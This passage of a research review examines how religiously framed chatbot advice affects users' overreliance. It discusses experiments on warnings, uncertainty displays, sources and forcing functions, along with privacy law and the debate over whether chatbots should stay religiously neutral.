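interaction = (rise in right advice followed) − (rise in wrong advice followed)

This equals the change in the calibrated trust score. The invented figures below show why an average cannot replace it. In every case, half of the advice is right and faith-matched wording raises overall acceptance from 50% to 60%.

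| Result | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 70% | 30% | – |
| Faith-matched, only right advice gains | 90% | 30% | +20 points |
| Faith-matched, both gain equally | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| Faith-matched, only wrong advice gains | 70% | 50% | −20 points |

Scores on a trust questionnaire might rise by the same amount in all three cases, although users become better judges of advice in one and worse in another. Researchers should report overreliance as well as the interaction, because the interaction is zero when people follow both correct and wrong advice ten points more often.

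In the factual quiz by Yazan and colleagues, pooling the chatbot's right and wrong answers hid the effect of trust, which appeared to make almost no difference to participants' accuracy. Each standard deviation of extra trust in chatbots multiplied a participant's odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 when the chatbot was right and by 0.7 when it was wrong.

The experiment's neutral and religious versions should be equally long and warm, because differences in length or friendliness could otherwise affect the result. A third version in the language of another faith would show whether the language must match the participant's own faith or whether any religious language has the same effect. Participants should include atheists and members of several religions, and should learn the correct answers before they leave.

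A study testing whether religious wording increases reliance on wrong advice more than on right advice would have to be large. Suppose people follow 80% of right advice with or without religious wording, but the wording raises the share of wrong advice they follow from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in effect, researchers would need about 635 decisions for each combination of wording (religious or not) and advice (right or wrong). At eight decisions per person, that is roughly 320 people. This estimate is approximate because it treats each person's decisions as independent, and a sample of this size would not be enough to compare one religion with another.

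### Warnings

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a fuller account of the risks in a preregistered experiment with 500 Americans. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" beneath five sample conversations about health. The others first read a series of cards that each named a risk, showed a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Some read about the risks of language models in general, and others about risks specific to health. Some also read how models work, for example that they generate text by probability.

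The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). The health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how models work had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.071), though a second statistical test gave p = 0.046, so there may be a small effect. The explanation had no detectable effect on people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, and the cards as a whole didn't raise that confidence either.

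The experiment did not measure whether anyone followed a wrong answer. People who trust a chatbot less may reject good advice along with bad, and the participants' comments suggest that many would not know how to tell the two apart. Participants often said they would check important information, but rarely said what they would check or how. Only those who knew more about AI became more confident about when to rely on it.

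The cards also did not change people's preference for chatbots over web search for emotional companionship. A warning about accuracy might likewise have little effect on someone who asks a chatbot for religious comfort.

A warning for a religious chatbot should probably be specific, given the stronger effect of the health cards. "This answer may give one school's ruling as though all Muslims accepted it" tells the user what to look for, unlike "AI can make mistakes." This wording is untested, and a user who sees it under every answer may stop reading it. According to a research review in *PaperTrail* (2026), simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can be effective. Zhou and colleagues could not test this because they had no group without a disclaimer.

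### Showing uncertainty

A chatbot that shows its uncertainty could direct attention to the answers most likely to be wrong, whereas a warning covers every answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, half of which the chatbot answered wrongly. One gave a single score for the whole answer. Another broke the answer into a diagram of arguments and scored each one. The third shaded individual words, with darker red for less certain ones.

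None of the displays made people more accurate. Participants with no display got 66% of the questions right, compared with 62% to 65% in the other groups. Shading the words raised agreement with the chatbot from 67% to 73%, with no sign that the increase was limited to its correct answers. The argument diagram reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web less often.

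One reason may be that models are often confident when they are wrong, so the displays showed people bad information. People may also have relied on the diagram instead of checking.

Expressing uncertainty in words might work better than giving scores. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot study in which the first phrase raised the rate at which people checked citations from 30% to 70%. But the pilot had only six participants, and its results don't separately show how often they accepted wrong answers.

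A chatbot would also have to express uncertainty consistently across faiths. The financial emails in Khan and colleagues' study used "should" more often when advising Christians than when advising Muslims and Hindus. If a chatbot hedged as unevenly, saying "I'm not sure" would protect some believers more than others, which is a reason for the audit to score certainty.

### Sources and time to think

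Of the measures in this section, clickable sources have the best evidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

A verse of scripture can look like a source but function as an explanation. When the chatbot cites Proverbs to the woman with the credit card, she can confirm that Proverbs praises storing up provisions, but the verse doesn't address 24% interest. A useful source would let her check the claim that might be wrong, so she needs a link to a debt calculator more than a link to the verse. For a question about religious law, the source should show which school holds the ruling as well as where the text appears.

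Sources have drawbacks too. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on links, and Sohn and colleagues cite research in which even irrelevant citations raised trust. Asking a second chatbot may be a quicker check. In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted more AI tools outside the experiment were more accurate overall. This is only a correlation, and two chatbots trained on similar text may repeat the same mistake.

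A chatbot can also slow the user down with "cognitive forcing functions", which are features that interrupt quick acceptance, for example by asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zhou and colleagues' review of earlier work found that these can reduce overreliance, even among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, but that the effects vary by task and user. According to *PaperTrail*, withholding direct answers also reduces overreliance, but it often takes people more time and does not reliably improve their judgement of which answers to accept.

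The content of the prompt probably matters as much as the pause. Asking the woman "What does the card charge, and what do your savings earn?" directs her to the two numbers that settle the question, while asking "Are you sure?" directs her to her feelings about stewardship. Feeling that she knows the subject would not protect her, since participants in the quiz by Yazan and colleagues who felt more familiar with a topic agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers. Someone who knows Proverbs well may feel familiar with a question that is really about interest rates.

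### Limits on what a chatbot remembers

A developer can also keep a user's faith out of the chatbot's memory unless the user asks to have it stored. Claude's opt-in for storing religious beliefs is one example. This would stop a remark about a funeral in March from shaping financial advice in June. It would not stop a remark from shaping advice in the same conversation, or the chatbot from inferring the user's faith from their vocabulary. A user who follows the Hanafi school would also have to say so in each conversation unless they had opted in.

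Some laws also restrict the use of data about religion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts data that reveal religious beliefs in a special category, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this category includes data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. By that reasoning, a stored profile that mentions weekly Mass probably counts as religious data even if it never includes the word "Catholic". The US has no comprehensive federal equivalent, but California classes religious beliefs as sensitive and gives residents the right to limit how businesses use such information.

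These rules govern how companies handle data, not whether their advice is right. A user could give explicit consent, get the religious chatbot she agreed to, and still receive bad advice.

Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how each company wants its models to behave. They suggest that the way models treat religion is therefore a by-product of training, and that developers should replace it with an explicit policy. People disagree about what that policy should be.

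### The dispute over neutrality

Some people think a chatbot should use religious framing only on request. Users who want a Christian answer can easily ask for one, but those who don't may never notice that their faith has shaped the advice. The chatbot may also guess a user's faith wrongly, as when a nurse asks about Ramadan on behalf of a patient. Even if it guesses correctly, it could present any conclusion as a religious duty, and in the stock-ranking experiment, reasons fitted to people's values changed their decisions. A company with hundreds of millions of users could also appear to be proselytising.

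Some religious critics object to mirroring even when users choose it. Dennis Petri, who directs the International Institute for Religious Freedom, declined an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, he writes that a worldview a developer can install with an instruction is "a costume". He wants tools that help him find out when he is wrong.

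The opposing view is that a chatbot that leaves religion out is also taking a side. Wingate and colleagues write that "secularism is not necessarily neutrality" and give the example of someone who says they made many mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. GPT-5.4 suggested sorting the mistakes into groups, apologising and writing rules for next year. It mentioned a spiritual adviser in passing but offered nothing else from the traditions of confession, repentance and forgiveness that many people rely on in that situation. A person in distress may not think to ask for them, and a rule of "only on request" puts the burden of asking on believers alone.

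This argument is stronger than the survey evidence behind it. The benchmark consists of the 150 of 343 questions with the largest gap between what people expected and what models did, so the gap partly results from the selection. The survey was also about a conversation between "two ordinary people", not one with a chatbot. The host of the Sinai and Synapses interview, speaking from within the religious world, called the project noble but worried that it made religion about itself again, "rather than being a voice for humanity as a whole".

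The two sides conflict most sharply on factual questions. Wingate and colleagues include "How old is the universe?" among the questions for which people expected religious content, and they fault GPT-5.4 for answering 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation narratives or young-earth views. The secular answer to this question is complete without them. A chatbot could accurately describe those views as beliefs, but if it presented them beside the measured age as another perspective, a reader could come away with the wrong number.

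Wingate and colleagues propose a compromise between the two positions. Where religion is relevant, a chatbot might mention religious resources as one possible path, ask whether the user wants that perspective, or suggest a member of the clergy. G20 Interfaith's *AI and Benchmarks* describes a different compromise called "principled pluralism". When a question concerns a particular tradition, most of the answer would give that tradition's own account, and the user could then ask for historical, sceptical or comparative views. This would let small religions be described in their own terms, but users wouldn't see criticism unless they asked for it. That seems acceptable when someone asks what Sikhs believe about charity, but risky when someone asks whether fasting will cure their diabetes.

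The most promising rule for reducing overreliance is to use religious framing only in the parts of an answer that depend on values or practice, and to state the facts separately. The chatbot could tell the woman that paying off her card would leave her about $600 better off after a year, then offer to discuss what her faith teaches about debt and saving. She might still decide to keep the full $5,000 for her own reasons, but she would know how much money that choice would cost her.
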